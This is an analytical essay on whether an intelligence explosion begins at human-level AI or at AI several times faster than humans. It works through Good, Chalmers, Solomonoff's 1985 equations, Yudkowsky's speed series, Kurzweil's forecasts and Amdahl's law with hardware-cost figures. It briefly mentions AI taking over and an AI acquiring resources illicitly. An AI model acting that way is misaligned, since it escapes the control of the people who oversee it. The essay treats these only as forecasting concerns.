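# Whether an intelligence explosion turns on human-level AI or on AI several times faster than humans

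## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The idea is about as old as AI research. People who expect such a period usually say it will begin when a machine reaches "human level". The transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability is called takeoff, and guesses at its length range from days to decades.

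Part of that spread comes from a disagreement about which point matters most. Parity is the point at which an AI can do AI research exactly as well and as fast as one competent researcher. Some forecasters treat parity as decisive because software copies easily, chips keep improving, and the AI's owner can buy more hardware to run it on, so one machine researcher soon becomes thousands. Others think almost nothing happens at parity, because the world has gained only one researcher. They think the decisive point comes later, either at the faster-than-human threshold, where AI of human ability works several times as fast as a person, or when machines together can do more research than the whole human profession.

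The disagreement hardly matters if AI becomes several times faster than humans a month after reaching parity with them. But if that takes ten years and an explosion requires the faster AI, a government that sees parity arrive still has a decade to act, and a forecaster who predicted an explosion at parity will look wrong for most of that decade.

### Good's argument starts above human level

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass" even the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is one such kind of work, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far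 behind.

Good's argument depends on the words "far surpass." He began with a machine well above every human being, and his reasoning does not carry over to one that merely equals a competent engineer. Such a machine would design machines only about as well as the engineer does, and human engineers designing at that level have not caused an intelligence explosion.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++, but the step from AI to AI+ is a separate premise. Chalmers at first based the timing of that earlier step on the general observation that computer technology always advances. He also separated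 the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which starts when human-level AI designs faster processors, runs on them, and so designs the next ones sooner. Neither process requires the other, and in Chalmers's terms a machine that only gets faster has not become more intelligent.

Good had required less of the machine in earlier versions of the argument. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, found a 1959 report in which Good needed only a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was "good enough" to start work on a better one. Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Intelligence like Newton's is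 at the top of the human range, or a little above it. Good estimated that the project would cost between about $50 million and $5 billion, and guessed that it would happen in 1978.

### Four events that people call the critical moment

The earliest candidate is the arrival of AI that can usefully improve AI. A system can do this by writing code or tuning a training run, even if it is much less capable than a human researcher. But being useful in this way does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast progress would bring, gives the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959. It made researchers slightly more productive, including those at Xerox working on the next photocopier, but the feedback died out almost at once.

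Parity is a narrower event, the moment when one running AI equals one researcher. It does not determine how many such AIs anyone can afford to run.

A third event comes when AI contributes more research effort than all human researchers together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the phrase "AI-human parity" for something close to this, a state in which AI systems collectively can do almost all the thinking that research requires, so "parity" can refer to two very different dates. The paper's illustration begins with the equivalent of 100,000 expert AI researchers, who then multiply past the world's roughly ten million human researchers. The starting population is 100,000 times what parity in the single-machine sense requires, but only one per cent of the human total. After collective parity, AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the paper's cautious scenario and twenty-five-fold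 in its aggressive one. If those rates also held before collective parity, growing from 100,000 to ten million would take nearly three years in the cautious scenario and about seventeen months in the aggressive one. Nick Bostrom's "crossover", after which an AI does most of the work of improving itself, is a related milestone.

Another threshold is the point at which events move too fast for people to follow. Chalmers cites a classification that links this idea to the writer Vernor Vinge and calls it the "event horizon" school. This threshold compares the pace of events with the pace of human institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates it by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Since people would not speed up along with the technology, the paper also suggests imagining that the century unfolds at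 its normal pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This could happen without any single AI thinking quickly, because a very large number of AIs working at human speed could produce more than any parliament could read.

### Ability, speed, copies and price

A machine can be better than a person in several ways, and the term "human-level" does not distinguish between them. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares them to baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. For AI, the quality of the cake corresponds to ability, meaning which problems a system can solve at all. Serial speed is how fast one running AI thinks compared with a human. The number of copies is how many instances of the same AI run at once.

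Serial speed differs from the speed of the electronics, because fast components do not by themselves make a machine think fast. In a passage collected on the website organism.earth, Good remarks that computers would probably pulse a million times as fast as the brain, but that an ultraintelligent machine would still need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations going on at once.

Running AI faster and running more copies of it both use the same compute, the processing capacity that runs the AI. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about automated AI companies, Greenblatt and Lifland assumed that an AI researcher working at human speed would use a fifth of an H100, a data-centre chip, and that one working fifty times as fast would use about ten. Ten chips could then run either fifty researchers at human speed or one at fifty times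 human speed. The estimate ignores some efficiency gains from running slowly, so the slow team might be somewhat larger. The hardware roughly fixes the number of copies multiplied by their speed, and the owner chooses between more copies and faster ones.

Making a worker faster can speed up a task more than adding workers does. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Research seems to be similar. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that science scales much better with time than with headcount, so that "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". One of his examples is the chess game that Garry Kasparov won over the internet against some five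 thousand people, even though the crowd played far better than its best individual members. Yudkowsky noted in a correction that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussion forum, which weakens the example.

How far this applies to machines depends on why large human groups do badly. If discoveries build on one another in a fixed order, extra copies of an AI will have to wait for earlier discoveries, just as extra scientists do. If the causes are slow speech, long schooling and bureaucracy, copies that pass skills directly to one another may avoid most of the problem. Yudkowsky favoured the second explanation but admitted that the sociology of science was not really his field.

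*At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace 2015) points out that people use "human-level" both for a machine that reproduces human thinking at any cost and for one that does so at the price of a human, and that the first could arrive years before the second. Cost parity is the later date, when a year's worth of research costs the same from an AI as from a person. AI Impacts (2014), a reference site on the future of AI, gives the example of an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. Whether that counts as human-level depends on the question. For an AI that might acquire resources illicitly, ability matters regardless of cost. For ordinary commercial AI development that builds up into an intelligence explosion, AI Impacts holds that the relevant standard is human level at human cost. The large surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022 used a stricter standard than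 parity, asking when machines would do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers, so their dates are not dates for parity.

### A field of a thousand researchers

Suppose a research field has 1,000 human researchers and adds N copies of an AI of equal ability, each running at s times human speed. The humans contribute 1,000 researcher-years of work a year, and the AIs contribute N × s.

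The price of AI work determines how much of it a given budget buys. Suppose the field's backers spend as much on AI as they already spend on employing 1,000 researchers for a year. If a researcher-year of AI work costs a thousand times the human price, the money buys one. It buys 1,000 if the prices are equal, and 10,000 if AI work costs a tenth as much.

| N × s | One way to reach it | AI price that gives it on a doubled budget | Total researcher-years a year | Effort compared with before |
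|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 copy at human speed | 1,000 times the human price | 1,001 | 1.001 times |
| 1,000 | 100 copies at 10 times human speed | the human price | 2,000 | 2 times |
| 10,000 | 1,000 copies at 10 times human speed | a tenth of the human price | 11,000 | 11 times |

The AI in the top row is as capable as the AI in the bottom row. In the top row, nobody outside the field would notice it. In the middle row, machines do half the work, and in the bottom row they do ten elevenths.

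The sum measures labour. Progress grows more slowly, partly because of the crowding that Yudkowsky described. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a hundred times the research effort in a given year speeds up progress only about thirtyfold, which amounts to raising effort to the power 0.75. By that rule, the elevenfold effort in the bottom row yields about six times the progress.

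The rule also implies that, for the same total labour, extra speed raises the pace of progress more than extra copies do. If the AIs work alone and N × s is fixed at 10,000, ten thousand copies at human speed are ten times the human workforce, and they make progress at 10 to the power 0.75, or 5.6, times the human pace. A hundred copies at a hundred times human speed are a team one tenth the size of the human workforce. In a year of its own working time, this team makes about 0.18 of the progress the human workforce made in a year. But it fits a hundred of those years into one calendar year, so its pace is about 18 times the human pace, roughly three times that of the ten thousand copies.

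That calculation assumes that nothing else slows the fast team down, but in AI research, experiments would. New ideas have to be tested, tests need compute, and a training run takes just as long however fast the researcher thinks. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which is 900 times the labour. They guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and most named the running time of experiments as the main obstacle. Greenblatt and Lifland imagined a larger increase, with a company of about 4,000 people replaced by 200,000 AI copies working at 50 times human speed, all as good as the best human researchers. That is 2,500 times the labour before counting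 the gain in quality, and their best guess was that progress would be about 20 times faster. Both exercises put the gain in progress far below the gain in labour, though they rely on guesses by a handful of people, and Forethought's five were found through the interviewers' own contacts.

The example also holds N and s constant. In reality both would change from month to month as chips and algorithms improved and owners bought more hardware, and most of the dispute is about how fast they would change.

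### Millwood's case against "human-level"

Ben Millwood argued in *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people should replace the label "human-level AI" with the particular capabilities they worry about. These include the ability to speed up AI research, take over, form its own goals and transform the economy. Human level is at best a proxy for each of these, and Millwood thought it becomes a worse proxy as AI gets closer.

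One reason is that skills improve at different rates. When an AI first reaches human level in every skill a task needs, it will already be far above human level in some of them, and it may still be poor at many things the task does not need. AI Impacts likewise concludes that the first "human-level" system will in practice probably be superhuman. Another reason is that machines can substitute one skill for another. The first chess programs to beat the world's best players very likely had worse intuition than their opponents, and won by searching more positions. A research AI with mediocre judgement about which idea to pursue might make up for it by trying all of them, if it had enough compute. So an explosion might not need human-level AI. Millwood accepted, however, that any part of research that still needs a person would eventually limit the whole, and suggested watching for the point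 at which AI makes full automation feasible.

Human-level AI may also not be enough for an intelligence explosion. Millwood observed that an AI that is truly only human-level speeds up research no more than one more human hire would, which is the increase of a tenth of one per cent in the top row of the table. Any dramatic speedup has to come from ways in which the AI is already better than a person, such as its breadth of knowledge, how cheaply it runs, or how easily its owner can duplicate it. There might also be obstacles that human-level researchers cannot quickly get past, however many of them there are.

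The arithmetic behind the point about the single hire is hard to dispute, but the word "only" is a weak spot, because a developer able to run one copy of a human-level AI may well be able to run a great many. In that case, the situation in the top row would last very briefly or never occur. But if the first such machine takes up all the hardware its owner can get, the field could stay near the top row for years. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff tried to work out how long this stage would last, using a model that goes from one machine scientist to ten thousand.

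## Solomonoff's 1985 model of the step from one machine scientist to ten thousand

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed lettered milestones on the way to very capable machines and tried to estimate when each would be reached. He had worked since the 1950s on machine induction, which means getting computers to generalise from data. The paper is five pages of rough estimates.

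Milestone C is a machine that can usefully work on improving itself. Solomonoff called this "a critical point" and said nobody had reached it. Newell and Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, to improve its own methods, and Lenat's program Eurisko had not found good rules of thumb for itself. Milestone E is a machine about as good as one human at solving problems in the fields its designers built it for, such as mathematics and science. Milestone F is machine capacity close to that of the whole computer science community, which Solomonoff equated with ten thousand machines. Milestone G is many times that capacity. He compared G to receiving the previous hundred years of major inventions and discoveries in one year.

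The paper therefore contains three candidates for the decisive threshold: useful self-improvement at C, parity with a human at E, and machines that match the whole profession at F. Solomonoff called C "critical", but it does not appear in his equations. In them, machines speed up AI only by making hardware cheaper, and a single machine hardly affects hardware cost. At the rate he assumed, one extra scientist among ten thousand would shorten a four-year halving of that cost by three and a half hours.

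### The ten years between E and F

Solomonoff thought the step from one machine scientist (E) to ten thousand (F) would take little more than ten years. Training the first machine would be expensive, but its owner could quickly copy its memory to another machine, so a duplicate would cost hardly more than its hardware. Hardware cost was halving about every four years, and the machine scientists already at work would help build the rest.

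Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. After five halvings, it would cost about $310,000 in 2005. After ten, it would cost about $10,000 in 2025, and ten thousand machines would cost $100 million.

A ten-year gap depends more on how many machines the owner can afford when E arrives than on falling prices. A price that halves every four years falls by a factor of only 5.7 in ten years, far too little to turn a budget for one machine into a budget for ten thousand. Under Solomonoff's equations (given below), an owner who can buy one machine a year at E needs about forty years to match the human profession, while an owner who can buy 300 a year needs about ten. At the 2005 price, 300 machines a year would have cost over $90 million, about nine times the $10 million a year that Solomonoff assumed for the later step from F to G. On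 $10 million a year, the gap would have been 21 years. If E comes later, the gap is shorter because machines are cheaper by then. The same $10 million a year gives a gap of ten years if E arrives in about 2018.

A jump in spending at E would have a much larger effect. A billion dollars a year from 2005 would have cut the gap to 2.4 years. A single order of $3.1 billion (roughly $9 billion in 2025 money) would have paid for all ten thousand machines at once, so the gap would have been only the time needed to make them. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put AI chip sales at about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The ten-year gap therefore depends largely on the assumption that nobody would spend very much.

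### The equations

Solomonoff's equations describe what happens once ten thousand machines are affordable. In them, t is time in years, c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both c and x start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machines, and when R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. A is a constant for how quickly research makes hardware cheaper.

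The community grows by whatever the money buys:

dc/dt = Rx

Hardware improves in proportion to the number of researchers working on it:

d ln x/dt = Ac

The left side of this second equation is the percentage rate at which computing per dollar improves. Solomonoff chose A so that a community held at its starting size would double x every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. A community twice as large would double x in two years.

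To combine the equations, rewrite the second one as dx/dt = Acx. The first says that x equals (dc/dt)/R, so dx/dt = (A/R) × c × dc/dt. The right-hand side is the rate at which (A/2R)c² grows. Since x and c both start at 1, it follows that x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1). Putting this into the first equation leaves c as the only unknown:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The square makes c infinite in finite time. Once c is large, growth is proportional to c², and the community doubles in about 5.8/c years, which is seven months when c is 10 and three weeks when c is 100. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take a finite time. If growth were proportional to c, each doubling would take equally long, as with compound interest.

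Solomonoff put the infinity 4.62 years away for a spending level of R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Direct integration gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, each about a tenth of a year less. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the time to the infinity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from cheaper hardware.

These years count from F, not E. Solomonoff put t = 0 at the moment when ten thousand machines cost $100 million, which his price trend placed in 2025. Spending $10 million a year then gives R = 0.1, and the infinity comes about eleven years later. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) repeated the equations and the printed times but placed t = 0 at the arrival of near-human machines, which would be E, contradicting Solomonoff's sentence about the $100 million. The confusion is understandable, because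 setting c = 1 at the start leaves out any machines bought earlier. Strictly, t = 0 is when F becomes affordable, and with R = 0.1 the machines need another 5.3 years to equal the people.

### Changing the assumptions

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail as they approach that point. He claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years, which would be G. The table shows how many years after t = 0 the community reaches several sizes under different assumptions, all with R = 0.1.

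| Assumption | c = 2 | c = 10 | c = 100 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's equations | 5.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| Cost never halves in less than a year | 5.3 | 10.1 | 13.7 | never |
| Research gets harder | 5.5 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| Research gets harder and researchers duplicate work | 5.7 | 13.9 | 20.3 | 26.7 |
| Cost halves every four years regardless of c | 5.8 | 16.2 | 29.7 | never |
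| Cost stops falling | 10 | 90 | 990 | never |

If hardware stops getting cheaper, there is no explosion, because the community grows by the same amount each year and G is almost a thousand years away. Solomonoff knew that he was relying on falling hardware costs. Vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had each arrived in time to keep costs falling, and he could see technologies coming that might do so for several more orders of magnitude. He wrote that any expectation of further decreases rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

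In the row where cost halves every four years regardless of c, the machines don't help improve hardware, but the ordinary trend continues. The community then takes 30 years instead of 11 to grow a hundredfold, a difference of 19 years. Only half a year of that difference arises in the first doubling, which takes 5.8 years without the machines' help and 5.3 with it, so anyone watching in those years would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

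The end of Solomonoff's curve is its least believable part. Between c = 10 and c = 100, about a year passes and the price of computing has to fall a hundredfold, which means halving every two months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that growth can reach infinity only if the time needed to go once round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero, and fast enough. He thinks that very unlikely. Some of the loops that matter are slow. Designing a successor to the light-based process that prints today's finest chips could take decades, and even existing chips need data centres, which take about two years to build at gigawatt scale, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the halving time could never drop below a year, growth would not reach infinity, but c would reach 100 less than three years later than Solomonoff forecast. A limit of two years or more would cause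 a much longer delay, because it would start to slow growth as soon as the machines equalled the people.

There is good evidence for another objection, that research gets harder as a field advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared growth in the number of transistors on a chip with the research effort behind it. They measured effort by dividing the research budgets of some forty chip and equipment companies by the wages of skilled workers. From 1971 to 2014, this effort grew 18-fold, while the number of transistors kept doubling every two years. By Solomonoff's second equation, 18 times the researchers should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

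Bloom and colleagues express the trend with an exponent, β, of 0.2 for chips, meaning that each researcher's contribution is inversely proportional to the 0.2 power of the progress already made. After a tenfold improvement, it takes about 1.6 times as many researchers to keep up the same percentage growth. Correcting the equation for this trend moves the infinity from 11.0 years to 14.6. The infinity disappears only if β is 1 or more. Chips look exceptional, since Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields, so a loop that depended on seed breeding would slow down.

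Transistor counts differ somewhat from computing power per dollar, but an estimate closer to Solomonoff's x gives nearly the same answer. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Tom Davidson's estimate from data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Each doubling of research input produced roughly 5.2 doublings of hardware efficiency (range 4.3 to 7.1), which corresponds to a β of about 0.19. *GATE* also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and its central figure implies that ten times the researchers produce only two and a half times the progress. Adding this to the model delays the infinity to nearly 27 years and the hundredfold community to 20. Duplication matters more here than the growing difficulty of the research, and nobody has measured it for machine researchers.

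### Chip prices since 1985

The cost of computing on AI chips has halved faster than every four years, the rate Solomonoff assumed. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025 after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (90 per cent interval 1.4 to 2.3). Its dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives that rate. Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the rate is about the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which also means a doubling about every 1.7 years. All these figures use the peak speed on the specification sheet, which chips seldom reach in real work.

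With a halving time of 1.7 years and R = 0.1, Solomonoff's equations put the infinity about six years after F instead of eleven. The gap between E and F also shrinks. The owner who can buy only one machine a year would match the profession in about twenty years instead of forty. A far larger industry produces today's improvements, as the 18-fold rise in research effort suggests, so the faster trend doesn't prove that hardware research is easier than Solomonoff supposed.

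His assumption that spending, R, stays constant has held up less well. Epoch AI's estimates imply that quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a sixteenfold increase in under three years. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and more than half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from buyers spending more. Solomonoff's model does not include the possibility that success attracts more money. If it did, c would grow faster at every stage.

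Solomonoff later revised his numbers. In the abstract of a talk called "Machine Learning --- Past and Future", included in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he put the halving time at about 18 months and wrote that he would be "much surprised" if the singularity took as long as 20 years. His website dates the abstract to 2003, while *Ray Solomonoff*, a bibliography kept by Royal Holloway in London, assigns the talk to a conference in July 2006. Twenty years have passed since either date. The halving time of AI chips is still about 18 months, so if machines have begun to speed up hardware research, the effect is too small to see in prices.

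### Two experts in the same head

After finishing the paper, Solomonoff added that hardware equal to a human brain might cost three to ten times as much as he had guessed, which at his rate would delay F by 6 to 13 years. But he also thought matching the computer science community might take only a third to a tenth of the hardware he had allowed, or much less, which would bring F forward.

Like Yudkowsky, Solomonoff blamed the slowness of speech, and he added that scientists can hardly share thinking they cannot put into words. In one large machine, every part could communicate with every other part quickly and in full detail. He thought "two experts in the same head" would be better than two in the same room. Multiplying a machine's capacity by n should therefore multiply its scientific output by much more than n.

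*GATE* assumes the opposite, that extra researchers add less and less. If a thousand brains' worth of connected hardware can do the work of ten thousand scientists, output rises as the 4/3 power of capacity, compared with the 0.4 power in *GATE*. Solomonoff had no data to support his assumption. His argument also fits a single large machine better than the ten thousand duplicates he had described a few pages earlier, which might have to send one another messages much as people do. But the assumption greatly affects the timeline. An owner who can buy 300 machines a year at E would own a thousand in under three years, and the long quiet period between parity and F would mostly disappear.

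Solomonoff's c increases with both the number of machines and their speed. The best-known version of his argument considers only speed. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls this version "Solomonoff's law" and takes the wording of the argument from Yudkowsky, who in 1996 imagined the researchers running on the computers, so that a year of their work took less calendar time with each new generation of chips.

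## Hardware growth after parity in Yudkowsky's and Kurzweil's forecasts

Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast and those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil both rely on computers continuing to improve after AI matches people. Yudkowsky expected the decisive change four years after parity. Kurzweil dates human-level AI to 2029 and the decisive change, which he calls the singularity, to 2045, and he regards the first as a preliminary to the second. Their intervals differ because Yudkowsky assumed that hardware improves with researchers' working time, while Kurzweil projects improvement over calendar time.

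### Four years from parity to infinity

The 1996 argument, as Chalmers quotes it, starts from a rule: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Subjective years are years as the worker experiences them. AI researchers at parity need two calendar years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the new computers at twice the speed, so the next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total is

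2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Like Solomonoff's equations, the series reaches infinity at a finite date, but here the number of researchers never changes. Only their speed does.

The AI is still fairly slow for most of the four years after parity. It runs at twice human speed after two years, four times after three, and eight times after three and a half. It reaches about 1,000 times human speed a day and a half before the end. Somebody who thinks the explosion begins when AI is several times faster than humans could therefore accept the whole series.

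The jumps are a simplification, since chips improve gradually. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, wrote the smooth version as an equation. If y is the research time that has passed for the AI and t is calendar time, then, in suitable units,

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

Research time becomes infinite when t reaches C. If the AI's speed starts at the human level and doubles every two years of research time, C is 2/ln 2, or 2.9 years. The smooth version is more than a year shorter because the AI benefits from each improvement before the doubling is complete.

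The same essay considers what happens if chip progress stalls for ten years of research time. The AI does that research at whatever speed it had when the stall began. This takes ten calendar years at parity, fifteen months at eight times human speed, and less than four days at 1,000 times human speed. An obstacle could therefore delay progress by a decade if it came just after parity, but would hardly matter if it came later.

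Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay "obsolete" and stopped endorsing both the date and the argument from hardware trends. Chalmers himself distrusted such dates because he thought the main obstacle to AI was software. But the failed date doesn't count against the series, because the series concerns only what happens after parity.

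### Adding intelligence to speed

The series makes the AI faster but no more capable, so after three years it is the same researcher working at four times the speed. In Chalmers's terms, this is a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion, but he also shows how the two could combine. Suppose each generation of machines takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Infinitely many generations would fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level.

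All the acceleration in this example comes from speed. After ten generations, speed has grown a thousandfold, but intelligence has grown only 2.6-fold. Without the faster machines, a gain of 10 per cent every two years would double intelligence about every fourteen and a half years. This is ordinary compound growth, which never becomes infinite. For intelligence to explode without faster machines, more intelligent designers would have to find bigger improvements or find them sooner, and the example assumes neither.

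The 10 per cent figure also requires a scale for measuring intelligence, which Chalmers adopted only to simplify the argument. He accepted that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but he thought human thinking was unlikely to be near the physical limits, so both might still go far beyond the human level.

### Kurzweil's sixteen years

In a Q&A about his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes machines that match human intelligence as "just the precursor". In his account, the singularity comes when technical progress is so fast that people without enhanced minds cannot follow it. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote.

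The billion comes from multiplying computing power per dollar by the number of dollars spent. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs this calculation from the book. The table uses the low end of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s, whose high end is 10²⁹, and holds spending constant, as his later figure implies. All capacities are in calculations per second.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
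|---|---|---|
| Capacity that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Capacity added in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains (10²⁶) | equal | a billion times |

Kurzweil puts the capacity of all human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, based on ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. He expects industry to add that much machine capacity every year from the early 2030s. He still doesn't date the singularity to that point, because he thinks human intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough.

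Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, treats parity with all human brains as an early point on an exponential curve and gives it no special status. Such a curve looks the same everywhere, but its effect on the world changes. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew at the same rate from 10 million to 20 million nodes, with far larger consequences.

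AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already transform the world. A billion times all human intelligence might make sense as an upper bound on the level by which something disruptive should have happened. The objection is stronger because Kurzweil's total counts some ten billion brains, while only about ten million people do research. If a tenth of the machine capacity did research as efficiently as people do, research effort would rise about a hundredfold. By the rule in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, progress would then be about thirty times faster, so a century of progress would take little more than three years. Kurzweil also expects the software by 2029, so he cannot reply that it will be missing.

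Kurzweil's billionfold gain also requires faster growth than the trends he reports. For $1,000 to buy a billion times as much computing power after fifteen years, the amount it buys has to double every six months. Yet Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about a year for information technologies in general, and notes that a billionfold gain then takes thirty years. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports a slower rate for computing, with a dollar buying about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. That is a doubling about every sixteen months, at which a billionfold gain takes forty years. At the doubling time of 1.7 years that Epoch AI found for AI chips, it takes 51. Starting from the top of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s reduces the required gain to a millionfold, but even that takes 27 years at sixteen months per doubling.

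The 2024 book keeps both dates but gives a smaller figure for the later one. In its opening chapters, Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s, making the nonbiological part of a mind thousands of times as capable as the biological part. By 2045 the extension will be "many millions-fold". Going from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or thirteen years at the newer rate, which fits the book's dates. The earlier book measures a year's output of machines, while the 2024 book measures an individual mind. Still, it is hard to see what ties 2045 to any particular quantity of computing when one book gives a figure of a billion for that year and the other gives millions.

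### Research time or calendar time

Yudkowsky had objected to Kurzweil's gap before either book appeared. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes asking Kurzweil at a meeting why AIs thinking a million times as fast as people wouldn't speed up technology. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, to stay on course. Yudkowsky called the answer "absolutely bizarre". On Kurzweil's timeline, $1,000 buys one human brain's worth of computing and, a decade later, a thousand brains' worth. This seems to leave out any speedup from using that computing to develop better computers.

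Only Yudkowsky's account of that exchange is available, and Kurzweil concedes more in his book than in the reported answer. In a passage quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, he imagines 1,000 scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and a thousand times as fast, who achieve a century of progress in an hour. He evidently multiplies speed by intelligence, since a million hours is about 114 years. So Kurzweil accepts that faster minds speed up progress. His defence would have to be that the trend, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, already includes this effect. In the 2024 book he attributes the trend to each advance in computing making the next one easier to design. On this view, AI researchers continue a process in which computers have always helped to build better computers.

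*Sustained Strong Recursion* contains a thought experiment that counts against this defence. Suppose engineers at Intel, the chip maker, had to work in 2008 with computers from 1998, or had received computers from 2018. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to nineteen with the older computers, or to seventeen with the newer ones. If the engineers were themselves software running on the chips, chips six doublings better would make them work 64 times as fast. The guess about Intel is open to doubt, since a reader replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky acknowledged having no inside knowledge of the company. But even if old computers would have slowed Intel severely, giving engineers faster tools helps much less than making the engineers themselves faster.

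Past data cannot settle the disagreement directly because human researchers have always thought at about the same speed, so chip progress that is exponential in calendar years is also exponential in years of research time. Yudkowsky preferred research time because research, rather than the passing of calendar years, causes chips to improve. That seems right for the part of the work that consists of thinking.

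The data suggest one correction to the series. Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold rise in chip research effort, which works out at about 14 per cent per doubling of transistors. If each doubling takes the AI 14 per cent more research time than the last, it takes 57 per cent as much calendar time instead of half. The sum is then 4.7 years instead of four, so growing difficulty of this size barely affects the forecast.

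### Work that takes calendar time

Making chips and running experiments are different, because a faster mind does not shorten them. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

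Suppose 90 per cent of hardware research speeds up with the AI, so that p = 0.9. At five times human speed, the research goes 1/(0.1 + 0.18) = 3.6 times as fast. At 1,000 times human speed, it goes 1/(0.1 + 0.0009) = 9.9 times as fast. Making the AI 200 times faster therefore speeds up the research by less than a factor of three, and no AI speed can make the research more than ten times as fast as it was originally. An AI several times as fast as a human provides a good part of the possible gain. This supports treating the faster-than-human threshold as the important one, but it also limits later acceleration unless the tenth of the work that does not speed up shrinks.

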